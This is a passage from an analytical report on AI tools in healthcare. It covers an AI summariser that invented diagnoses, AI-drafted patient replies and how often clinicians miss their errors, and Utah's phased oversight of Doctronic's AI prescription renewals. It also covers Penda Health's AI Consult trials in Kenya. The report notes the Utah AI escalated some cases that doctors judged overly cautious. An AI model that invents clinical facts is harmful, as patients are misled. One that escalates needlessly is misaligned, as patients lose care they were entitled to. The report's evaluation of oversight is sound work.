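Noticing an error is not always enough to stop it. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a healthy London man in his mid-twenties who was invited to a diabetic eye screening, though he had never had diabetes. His GP practice used an AI tool called Annie, made by Anima Health, to summarise incoming documents. Around the time he went to hospital with severe tonsillitis, the tool produced a summary that listed chest pain, probable angina, type 2 diabetes and medicines with doses. It gave the hospital's address as "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

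A staff member had spotted the mistake and started to correct it but, according to an NHS representative, was then distracted and saved the original version. The false entry stayed in the record until the man came in for a routine blood test and a nurse questioned the diagnosis.

The NHS representative called it a one-off human error. Another NHS employee told Nolan that such errors are fairly inevitable when an AI produces completely inaccurate summaries. Both explanations can be true, but only the second suggests what to change. The error would have been less likely if the software had kept the AI's version out of the record until someone actively accepted it.

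The man suffered little beyond some worry. A false entry can do more harm later, because drafting software takes facts from the record. If he asked his practice about a new medicine, the AI might draft a reply suited to someone with diabetes and heart disease, and a reviewer who checked the draft against the record would find that the two matched.

### Time, uptake and length in live use

Clinicians ignore most drafts in live use, which limits the harm a bad draft can do. Hu and colleagues summarise the first two large pilots, both from 2024. In the pilot by Garcia and colleagues, clinicians used about 20% of the drafts. They spent as long as before on reading and writing but reported less workload and exhaustion. In the pilot by Tai-Seale and colleagues, doctors with drafts spent longer reading, took the same time to reply and sent longer messages.

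Later results are only slightly better. In Groningen, 100 clinicians sent 919 replies over 16 weeks. They started from the draft in 58% of them, but kept at least a tenth of its text in only about a quarter of all replies. For that quarter, clinicians took 19 seconds longer before they began to write and saved 14 seconds while writing. These replies took 153 seconds in total, compared with 157 for replies written from scratch, which is not a significant difference. Two and a half minutes leaves little time to check a draft against the record. The replies that used a draft were also longer, at 54 words instead of 34. The clinicians were hospital specialists who chose when to use a draft, so easier messages may account for some of the differences.

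*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York for most of a year. They used 19.4% of the drafts. Replies went out 6.76% faster, or about 20 seconds per message according to NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. In another pilot, described in *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, support staff saved 23 seconds per message and clinicians saved three. A single extra check of a medication list would take up the three seconds clinicians saved.

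Clinicians in these pilots also edited more than the doctors in Biro's experiment. In a live study by Afshar and colleagues, which Hu and colleagues include, staff used 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. That is encouraging, but in Biro's experiment editing did not always remove the errors.

### How many harmful errors get through

A simple calculation shows how the quality of the drafts and the quality of the review combine:

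harmful replies per 1,000 drafts = 1,000 × share of drafts with a harmful error × (1 − share of those errors that reviewers catch)

Suppose that 2% of drafts contain a harmful error, that clinicians catch 40% of these errors, and that they use every draft. Of 1,000 drafts, 20 would contain a harmful error, and 12 of those would reach patients. A nurse who handles 50 drafts a day would get through 1,000 in 20 working days, and so would send about one harmful reply every other day. Both rates are assumptions, though 40% is a little better than the one third that doctors caught in Biro's experiment.

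| Drafts with a harmful error | Reviewers catch one third | Reviewers catch 40% | Reviewers catch 80% | Reviewers catch 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3.3 | 3 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2% | 13.3 | 12 | 4 | 1 |
| 7% | 46.7 | 42 | 14 | 3.5 |

*Harmful replies that reach patients, per 1,000 drafts*

Halving the error rate from 2% to 1% cuts the number of missed errors from 12 to six. To achieve the same through better review, clinicians would have to raise their catch rate from 40% to 70%. That is probably much harder if physicians are still as vulnerable to AI errors after 20 hours of training as the trial in Pakistan suggests.

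The error rate and the catch rate may not be independent. If reviewers relax because the drafts have improved, and their catch rate falls from 40% to 20%, then at a 1% error rate they will let through eight harmful replies per 1,000 drafts instead of six. Patients would still be better off than with the old model, even if reviewers caught nothing and let through all ten. But if the new model's error rate were above 1.2%, reviewers who caught nothing would leave patients worse off than with the old model.

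Fewer harmful replies also reach patients when clinicians use fewer of the drafts. If they use only a fifth, and pick them without regard to hidden errors, the number falls from 12 to 2.4 per 1,000 drafts generated. A campaign to get staff to use more drafts could therefore raise the number of harmful replies fivefold, even if the AI and how carefully staff read its drafts stayed the same. Clinicians also make errors in the replies they write themselves, and a service needs to count those too before it can say whether drafts make patients less safe.

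### Sources and explanations

One remedy is to show the reviewer the source of each claim. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 physicians in dermatology. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with citations to guidelines, textbooks or case reports. The physicians judged whether the citations supported the answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

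Physicians were more willing to accept the AI's advice when a citation seemed to support it, whether the advice was right or wrong. When a physician had been wrong and the AI was right, the physician switched to the correct answer 76.9% of the time if a citation seemed to support it, and 34% of the time if none did. When the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the AI, but in only eight of 23 if one did. These last numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, so the questions may have differed in difficulty. Still, a service should not treat a list of references as a safeguard. Links to the patient's own record may work better in an inbox, because a nurse can check a kidney result more quickly than a guideline, but the study did not test them.

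Explanations also have a poor record of protecting clinicians from biased AI advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing physicians the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect of its biased answers, though the estimate was very imprecise. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased AI advice.

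### Warnings about doubtful drafts

There is better evidence for marking the advice that is most likely to be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a score and traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three LLMs of different families. This second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9.

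The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it cannot show which one helped. Other models may find a planted error more easily than a natural one, because LLMs trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. A busy nurse would want each doubtful sentence marked, but that is harder to do than showing one light per case.

Results from the checker that Chen and colleagues built for real drafts suggest that errors are hard to catch. The better version compared each draft with up to five similar past messages and clinicians' replies to them. It found 58% of the specific errors that the physician had marked, while the version without past replies found 29%. More than half of the errors that the better version reported were ones the physician had not marked.

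Suppose this checker also flags 58% of the 20 harmful errors in the worked example, and reviewers catch 80% of the flagged errors and 40% of the rest. Then about seven harmful replies reach patients instead of 12. If reviewers assume that unflagged replies are safe and catch only 20% of the unflagged errors, about nine reach patients, and much of the benefit of flagging is lost.

### Test errors and fewer drafts

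A service can also put drafts with known errors into the inbox, as Biro and colleagues did in their simulation. The software would stop these drafts from being sent and immediately tell the clinician what was wrong. With 100 test drafts spread across its staff, a service could estimate a catch rate of 40% to within about ten percentage points. That would replace the most uncertain figure in the worked example with a measured one. Regular tests might also make clinicians more careful, but this is unproven. The tests take staff time, and the service has to make sure they don't delay replies to real patients.

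The evidence for limiting the number of drafts is indirect at best. In New York, the software wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no reply, and staff may have read many of these unnecessarily. An easy first step would be to skip those drafts, if the software can predict which messages need a reply. A service could also switch drafting off where staff rarely find it useful. In Groningen, oncologists started from the draft in 21% of replies, and ear, nose and throat specialists in 93%. Capping the number of drafts per shift could give staff more time for each one, but the pathology study gives little reason to expect that slower work alone would stop them from accepting wrong advice.

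### Writing one's own view first

Clinicians who form their own opinion before they see the AI's have something to compare it with. *AI Consilium* summarises a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion. Both improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources. The result is stronger evidence for using AI advice than for using it in a particular order.

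Writing an answer before seeing the AI's also gives limited protection against its errors. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, all the physicians did this, but they still changed 15 of 23 correct answers to match a wrong AI answer that seemed to have a source. The pathologists had also made their own estimates first.

A clinician answering inbox messages has no use for a draft after writing a full reply. It is more realistic to have the clinician read the patient's message and record how urgent it is before the draft appears. At ten seconds a message, this would take a nurse with 50 messages about eight minutes a day, which is more time than the drafts have saved clinicians in most of the live studies. A service could ask for the urgency rating only when a message describes new symptoms. Deciding first whether a vomiting child needs to be seen today might have helped some of the 15 doctors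 who accepted the diagnosis of a stomach bug.

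## When can a clinician stop checking every case?

Checking every case takes up clinicians' time, and the experiments with AI drafts suggest that clinicians still miss many errors. Most services will therefore want to check less at some point. Utah has published a plan for this in a pilot with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions. At first, doctors approve each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. Later, they review renewals that have already gone to the pharmacy, and eventually only a sample of them.

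### What Utah waived

Utah normally allows only licensed professionals to authorise prescriptions. Since 2024, the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has been able to temporarily suspend a state rule for one company, if the agency responsible for the rule agrees. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms for Doctronic. The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title. The state's licensing division agreed not to act against Doctronic for letting an AI authorise prescription renewals, or against a clinician merely for being the named prescriber. Patients can still sue if a renewal harms them.

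The waiver lasted 12 months from 24 October 2025. The state announced the launch on 6 January 2026, which left about nine and a half months for live use. The office could end the agreement at any time, for any reason.

The AI may renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. These drugs include common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, as well as contraceptives, blood thinners and steroid tablets. The AI is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The office also excluded injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

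### One renewal, step by step

Suppose a man takes lisinopril for high blood pressure. He has four tablets left and his prescription has run out. He opens a free account with Doctronic. Before discussing the prescription, the company has to tell him that he is dealing with an AI, how it will use his data and where he can complain. An outside service then verifies his identity.

The patient photographs the bottle, and the software reads the drug, the dose and the name on the label. If the name isn't his, the process ends. Otherwise the software looks him up in Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. If it finds a more recent prescription with a different dose, his case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah.

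The AI then asks how he takes the tablets, what they are for and whether they are working. It also has to ask about side effects, other medicines and supplements, allergies, recent illness and any blood tests he should have had. It compares his answers with clinical guidelines and either recommends renewal or escalates the case to a doctor. He can ask for a doctor at any point.

In the first phase, a doctor reviews the recommendation before the prescription goes to the pharmacy. The pharmacist can see that it came from an AI and can refer it back to a Doctronic doctor.

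The process is good at catching a wrong name or an old dose, but it depends heavily on what the patient reports. Suppose the man has been taking supermarket ibuprofen for his knee, and a recent hospital test showed that his kidneys are getting worse. Surescripts would show neither fact, and the reviewing doctor may not see them either unless the man mentioned them to the AI.

### 250 patients, or 250 for each group of drugs?

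The signed agreement divides the pilot into three phases:

| Phase | Cases | Doctors' review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5 to 10% of renewals each month |

The signed agreement for Utah's AI prescription refill program counts 250 patients overall in the first phase, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since changed the rule. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now moves to Phase 2 separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and only with the office's approval. The FAQ doesn't date the change. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026), a law firm's note from 14 January, reported that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions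 in each drug class, which suggests that the parties had agreed on the change by about the time of the launch.

The new rule is much better, because 250 patients spread across 190 drugs would have averaged little more than one case per drug, and most cases would have involved a few common tablets. By the rule of three, even 250 cases without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to 1.2%. The drug list attached to the agreement has at least nine classes. If the office uses these as its groups, doctors will have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions, 250 for each, before all the groups can move on.

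A class can still mix drugs with very different risks, so the riskier drugs need their own count. The list puts low-dose aspirin in the same class as apixaban, a strong blood thinner. Under a simple count by class, 250 aspirin renewals could move apixaban to Phase 2 before a doctor had reviewed any apixaban renewals.

The agreement also doesn't say what results Doctronic needs in Phase 1, only what it must measure, including how often doctors agree with the AI. The office can refuse to let a group advance, but outsiders can't check its decision against a published threshold.

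### The first five months

The state released results after five months, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports as percentages. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of these recommendations. It escalated the other 28%, and the doctors considered 69% of the escalations appropriate. For every 100 requests, that works out as follows:

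| The AI's decision | The doctor's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 66 |
| Renew | Wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result | 6 |
| Escalate | Agreed | 19 |
| Escalate | Thought it overly cautious | 9 |

The office welcomed the excess caution in a new system, but the six renewals that doctors were not ready to approve matter more for safety. Doctors wanted more than a simple renewal in about 25 of every 100 requests, and the AI had recommended renewal in roughly a quarter of those. In Phase 1, the doctor can get the missing result before the patient receives the tablets, whereas in Phase 2 the patient may already have them.

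Most of these disagreements were probably not dangerous. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's public status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk in each disagreement as at most minor to moderate.

TechTarget's report doesn't give the number of cases, so the percentages are hard to judge. If the AI had recommended 100 renewals, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 84 to 95%. With 1,000, the range would be 89 to 93%.

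It is also unclear who employed the reviewers. They probably worked for Doctronic, since the agreement requires them to be licensed physicians and elsewhere refers to the company's "in-house licensed physicians". State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the Medical Licensing Board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another, but gives no figures. The slides list an independent evaluation as "initiated", without results. A separate outside team tried to make the system misbehave and found potential weaknesses, but the office concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

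### Why agreement is weaker evidence than patients' health

The reviewing doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the man on lisinopril never mentioned his kidney test, the AI and the doctor could agree on the renewal and both be wrong. Reviewers may also accept a recommendation too easily, as many doctors did with the faulty drafts in Biro's experiment.

High agreement is also easier to reach when doctors would approve most requests. If "overly cautious" means that the doctor would have renewed the prescription, doctors were willing to renew about 74% of prescriptions, and software that approved every request would have matched them equally often. Doctronic's AI matched them 85% of the time across renewals and escalations, which is better than approving everything, but by less than a reader might assume from the 91% figure.

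Doctors who work for the company have an interest in the result, because a high rate of agreement with the AI lets their employer pay for fewer reviews. Even if they are honest, they may judge borderline cases in the AI's favor. Outside doctors would provide better evidence if they recorded their own decisions before seeing the AI's.

Patients need to know whether the renewals keep people well. Finding out requires comparing hospital admissions, side effects and adherence with those of similar patients who renewed in the usual way. In *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce promised to track safety, adherence and costs and to publish the findings. But the office scheduled most outcome measures for the later phases, so doctors could stop checking renewals in advance while the first patients' outcomes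 are still unknown.

Doctronic has to report complaints and any harm it learns of, but it will miss some harm if it doesn't follow up with patients. Holding back Phase 2 until a large outcome study is complete would be unreasonable, but the company could contact each Phase 1 patient when the renewed supply runs out, at most 90 days after the renewal, and ask about side effects and hospital visits.

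### The licensing board's call for suspension

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It also argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at every refill, because the dose may need changing or a new drug may interact with the old one. Without that reassessment, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

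The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the AI did its own full assessment. It stressed that the pilot was still in Phase 1, so a doctor was approving every renewal. The department invited the board to examine the data and promised to involve it more in future pilots.

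The reply defends Phase 1 well but is weak on the plan as a whole. The board's main worry was what would happen without a doctor's approval, and in Phase 2 the state can no longer point to that approval. The state may well have been right not to stop a pilot in which doctors approved every renewal, but it still has to show that Phase 2 will be safe.

The two sides also use different baselines for the AI: the board described how doctors ought to renew prescriptions, while the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, described how they often do. In the memorandum's account, a covering clinician works through a queue of requests and gives each a limited review. An AI that asks every patient about side effects might do better than this, but nobody can yet say whether it does, because, as the office acknowledged, there is little precise national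 data on how carefully clinicians review renewals.

Supporters also point to the harm caused by missed medication. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes 125,000 preventable American deaths a year to patients not taking medicines as prescribed. That is a reason to make renewals easier, but it doesn't show how many deaths faster renewals would prevent, since people also stop taking medicines because of side effects, cost or forgetfulness.

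### Should the AI need the patient's health record?

In its memorandum, the office considered whether Doctronic should have to see a patient's health record before renewing a prescription. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, while a full record may also include kidney tests, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and a hospital doctor's decision to stop a drug. The office accepted that the extra information in a full record matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers.

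The office considered three options and chose Option B. Option A would have required either the record or a free video appointment with a clinician before a renewal. Under Option B, Doctronic would recommend these steps on the patient's first or second visit and note the reason if the patient declined. Option C would have changed nothing.

Its best argument was access. By one estimate, 22.1% of Utah's adults have no primary care provider, and some of them have no usable record to retrieve. The office also noted that Utah's pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. But a local pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency refill is only a stopgap.

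The office's safety argument was less convincing. It said the record would add little because the pilot already excluded the drugs that depend most on recent test results. But in the same memorandum, the office describes kidney tests as relevant to metformin and liver tests as relevant to statins, and both are on Doctronic's list. It also proposes a recent blood test for patients taking chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug on the list.

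The memorandum's rules for particular drugs are more protective than Option B. For the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, the AI would have to ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned operations, and send the case to a doctor if the patient answered "yes" to any of these questions. The first renewal would last only 30 days, a doctor would see the patient at about day 90, and Doctronic would need current laboratory results before releasing the drug. The office also proposed removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and has since removed both flecainide and butalbital, a sedative used in some headache tablets.

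### Accountability, widening scope and the FDA

According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, wrote in *JAMA Health Forum* that the contract was unclear about Doctronic's accountability if a prescribing error injures a patient. The company's terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". In May, the office proposed deleting that statement, which suggests that her concern was justified.

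Mello's second concern was that a company could substantially change its tool once it was in use, without the scrutiny it received before launch. The agreement could allow this, because the office's director can approve changes to the plan in writing after consulting the licensing division, and the phase rules don't restart the count of reviewed renewals after a software update. Doctors could therefore review 250 renewals by one version and then stop checking a later version's renewals in advance.

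TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* describes a March analysis in the same journal, apparently Mello's, which credited Utah with meaningful safeguards but found limited pre-launch evidence. Doctronic's application to the state relied on a study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study, and it tested diagnosis and treatment of new illness rather than the renewal of long-term drugs.

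The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software. Utah says its agreements suspend only state rules and leave the FDA's authority intact, and the contract makes Doctronic responsible for any federal permission it needs. The state's FAQ cites no FDA decision on Doctronic, so the state waiver should not be taken as FDA clearance.

### The expansion of October 2026

Utah had already approved a second renewal pilot, by Legion Health, for some psychiatric drugs. On 5 October 2026 it announced three more pilots, described in Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). August AI will renew existing prescriptions for stable adults. Expect Fitness will use AI to draft pelvic floor exercise plans, which physical therapists will review at first. Nolla Health's AI assesses acne and chooses a treatment, which goes further than renewing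 a prescription.

The state also signed framework agreements with two large health systems, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that their departments can propose pilots, but the state must still approve each one. Staffing is one reason for the interest. In KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026), an Intermountain executive said he expected up to 40% of today's providers to retire by 2035.

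The newer agreements are stricter in several ways. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation* sets pass marks for Legion. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) gives the number of patients in each of Nolla's stages, and the office's FAQ gives the agreement rate.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
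|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renewing about 190 drugs | Renewing some psychiatric drugs | Treating acne with eight creams and gels |
| Review before sending | 250 prescriptions per drug group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Review of every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients, weekly |
| Agreement needed to leave the first stage | No figure in the signed agreement | Above 98% | At least 95%, with no missed exclusions |

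If all three companies count agreement the same way, Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would fail both of the other companies' tests. Legion can have at most four disagreements in its first 250 requests, and Doctronic's rate would produce about 22.

Nolla met with the licensing board before its launch, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee its reviews. These steps address two of the complaints about Doctronic, late consultation and review by the company alone. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, still objects to AI practising medicine on its own and doubts that it can meet the standards expected of humans.

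Officials confirmed in April that Doctronic was in Phase 1, and the office's FAQ doesn't report a move to Phase 2. The original term ended in October 2026. The FAQ, which already covers the new pilots, states that the office decides whether Doctronic continues, but not whether it has made that decision. The office could also extend the term by a year without moving Doctronic to Phase 2, in which case a doctor would still have to approve every prescription renewal.

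### Five conditions for checking less

Utah's experience suggests some conditions a service should meet before a clinician stops approving every case. The first is that the task is narrow enough for doctors to write down in advance when a request must be refused. Nolla's eight acne treatments come close to being that narrow. Renewing 190 drugs is many tasks, because safely renewing apixaban requires different questions from safely renewing an allergy tablet. An open advice chat such as Mo is broader still, since patients can bring up anything.

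Someone also has to be able to correct a mistake before it does serious harm. The worst likely effects of Nolla's creams are redness, dryness and peeling, so a weekly review may be soon enough. A week is too long when someone who has started to bleed is given a blood thinner. Shorter supplies help only if a doctor reviews the renewal before the harm occurs, and Doctronic's agreement sets no deadline for that review in Phase 2. Wrongly refusing a renewal can also hurt patients, so doctors need to check some refusals.

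The service needs to know how many cases the AI should have escalated but didn't, which the share of escalations that doctors consider appropriate doesn't measure. It can estimate this by having outside doctors examine approved renewals, and by testing the AI with simulated patients who mention bleeding or pregnancy only in passing. A person also has to respond to escalations in time. Legion's AI must escalate immediately if it detects suicidal thoughts, but TechRepublic reports that urgent reviews have up to 24 business hours to reach a clinician's queue. If the company counts eight-hour days, that could be three working days.

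The number of reviewed cases should depend on how much harm an error could do. A hundred may be enough for acne creams, but a few hundred are too few for a drug that can cause a fatal bleed. The cases have to involve the same drug and the same version of the AI, and somebody should have followed up the patients. On the published evidence, Doctronic has not met these conditions for every drug on its list. The case for Phase 2 is strongest for low-risk drugs such as allergy tablets, and Utah could move those to Phase 2 first while doctors continue to approve prescriptions for blood thinners.

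Finally, the service needs a way to return to full review, with triggers fixed in advance. In Utah's acne and pelvic health pilots, a company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and doctors then resume checking every case. Doctronic's signed agreement has no such automatic trigger, though the office can order changes or end the pilot. Returning to full review also requires enough doctors. A company that has kept only enough doctors to review a 5% sample would have to check up to 20 times as many renewals. It should either keep more doctors on call or stop accepting requests until it has them.

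## What have large trials in live care found?

Researchers can tell whether an AI assistant makes patients healthier only by following patients who had it and similar patients who did not. Alan's randomised comparison of Mo measured satisfaction, and Brodeur and colleagues had no comparison group for AMIE. Much of the best evidence on patients' health comes from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, and has studied a tool called AI Consult twice. The tool checks clinicians' notes in the background, and patients never see what it writes.

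### How AI Consult works

Penda's 16 clinics are open day and night and see more than 1,000 patients a day. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has had three years of training followed by one year of supervised work. Clinical officers often have no senior colleague to ask.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of the tool. In the first, launched in February 2024, clinicians had to click a button to get feedback from an LLM. Penda's quality team checked 100 random cases and found no unsafe advice. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice, so the second version, from January 2025, runs automatically.

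Suppose a clinical officer sees a child with a cold and enters an antibiotic in the medicines field. When she leaves the field, the record system sends her notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o, along with a summary of Kenyan guidelines and examples of good answers. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concerns and appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell that she can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that she has to read and acknowledge before continuing, but she can still prescribe the antibiotic.

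Penda needed several attempts to settle when to run the check and how serious a gap had to be to turn the light red. It first considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Early versions also showed red for many missing details of the patient's history. These alerts were reasonable, but there were too many for clinicians to act on, so Penda relaxed that rule and kept red for gaps such as missing vital signs (for example, temperature or pulse).

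### The first study: fewer errors in the notes

Penda gave the second version to half of its clinicians and compared 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians in 15 clinics. Independent physicians then looked for errors in the visit notes. Clinicians with AI Consult made fewer errors of all four kinds:

| Kind of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Errors per 100 visits without it | Errors per 100 visits with it |
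|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 28 | 19 |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 36 | 32 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 35 | 29 |
| Treatment | 13% | 55 | 48 |

The last two columns are approximate figures calculated from the reductions and the number of visits needed to avoid one error, both of which Korom and colleagues report. They show that the physicians still found fault with the treatment in nearly half of the visits where the clinician had the tool.

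The benefit grew after an induction period, when Penda began what Korom and colleagues call active deployment, an organised effort by the clinics to help clinicians understand the tool and persuade them to use it. The share of visits in the AI group that triggered a red alert at the first check fell from 45% at the start to 35% by the end. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians had learned to avoid the errors before the tool flagged them. That is plausible, but clinicians can also avoid some red alerts by filling in the record more completely, and Penda was still adjusting the tool during the induction period.

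In routine follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Penda's safety reports contained no case in which the tool's advice had actively caused harm.

Independent physicians rated the visits, which matters because several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI. The physicians' ratings showed a 13% reduction in treatment errors, but grading by GPT-4.1 gave a figure of 22%, so a clinic that used one LLM to judge another's effect would have reported a considerably larger benefit.

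### The randomised trial

The second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026), examined patients' health directly. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics. Fifty-two had AI Consult and 51 used the same record system with the tool switched off. The researchers randomised officers instead of patients because what an officer learned from the AI could carry over to patients assigned to care without it.

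Between April and July 2025, researchers enrolled 9,691 patients who had come with a new problem or were under 18, excluding anyone who needed emergency care immediately. Research assistants who did not know which officers had the AI phoned the patients 3 and 14 days later.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Two family physicians from a panel of six reviewed each possible case, again without knowing which group the patient was in.

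Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After statistical adjustment, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show a benefit.

### How AI can look worse overall and better after adjustment

The two results are in opposite directions because the percentages pool all patients, while the adjusted figure accounts for which clinic each patient attended and which officer they saw. This adjustment can change the result if some clinics have sicker patients and the two groups are unevenly spread among the clinics.

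An invented example with two clinics shows the effect:

| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, sicker patients | 16 of 400 (4%) | 30 of 1,000 (3%) |
| Clinic B, healthier patients | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 3 of 400 (0.75%) |
| Both clinics | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) |

The AI cuts failures by a quarter in each clinic, but the AI group has a higher overall failure rate because most of its patients come from clinic A, where failures are more common.

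Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal in their results, but the clinics were unevenly represented in the two groups. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the AI group and 9% of the control group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. If treatment failed more often at clinics like Zimmerman, the pooled percentages would be biased against the AI. A future trial could avoid most of this imbalance by randomising officers separately within each clinic.

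The adjusted figure is the better one to use, and it comes from the trial's primary analysis. However, the data are also reasonably compatible with no effect. In another analysis, the results favoured AI in 14 of the 16 clinics, but that method pulls each clinic's result towards the average of all of them, so these are not 14 independent confirmations. The trial doesn't establish that AI reduced treatment failure by 23%, or that it made no difference.

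### Better notes and unheeded alerts

The expert panel also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. When officers had AI Consult, the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis, 71% higher for the treatment plan and 68% higher for the completeness of the notes. These differences were very unlikely to be due to chance.

One weakness of the ratings is that the software let officers copy parts of the AI's suggestions into the record. A panel reading a well-phrased treatment plan cannot tell whether the officer carried it out, or whether she would have done the same thing without writing it down. Agweyu and colleagues describe how they hid the officer's group from the panel that judged treatment failures, but are less explicit about the notes. Even if the group was hidden, the LLM's style might have revealed it.

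The panel then examined 1,000 red (serious) alerts, which appeared in a pop-up that the officer had to read. It judged the AI's advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and to some degree unsafe or inappropriate in 42, or about one in 24.

Officers followed the alert's advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officer's response justified in only 284 cases. The 716 unjustified responses far outnumber the cases in which officers ignored the advice, so the panel must also have faulted many officers who followed part of it.

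This is the reverse of the problem with draft replies, where doctors accepted too much, probably because accepting a draft saves work, while accepting a red alert means reopening a decision, perhaps in front of the patient. The trial also added no incentives to use the tool, whereas the first study found its largest effects after Penda had begun to promote it.

### Prescriptions, costs and safety

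The trial found no clear difference in several decisions that directly affect patients. Among patients with a fever of 38°C or more, 76% in the AI group and 79% in the control group received antibiotics. The groups were also similar in their use of malaria drugs, in new diagnoses of high blood pressure and in the care of malnourished children. Some of these comparisons involved few patients (only 59 people received a malaria drug), so the trial could easily have missed a real improvement.

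Officers with the AI tool did worse than the control group on one measure. They classed 50% of the relevant patients as at risk of type 2 diabetes, compared with 54% in the control group. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the AI had already identified some of these patients as having diabetes, which would take them out of the at-risk category, but the data don't show whether this is the reason. In both groups, only about one in 20 at-risk patients had a test.

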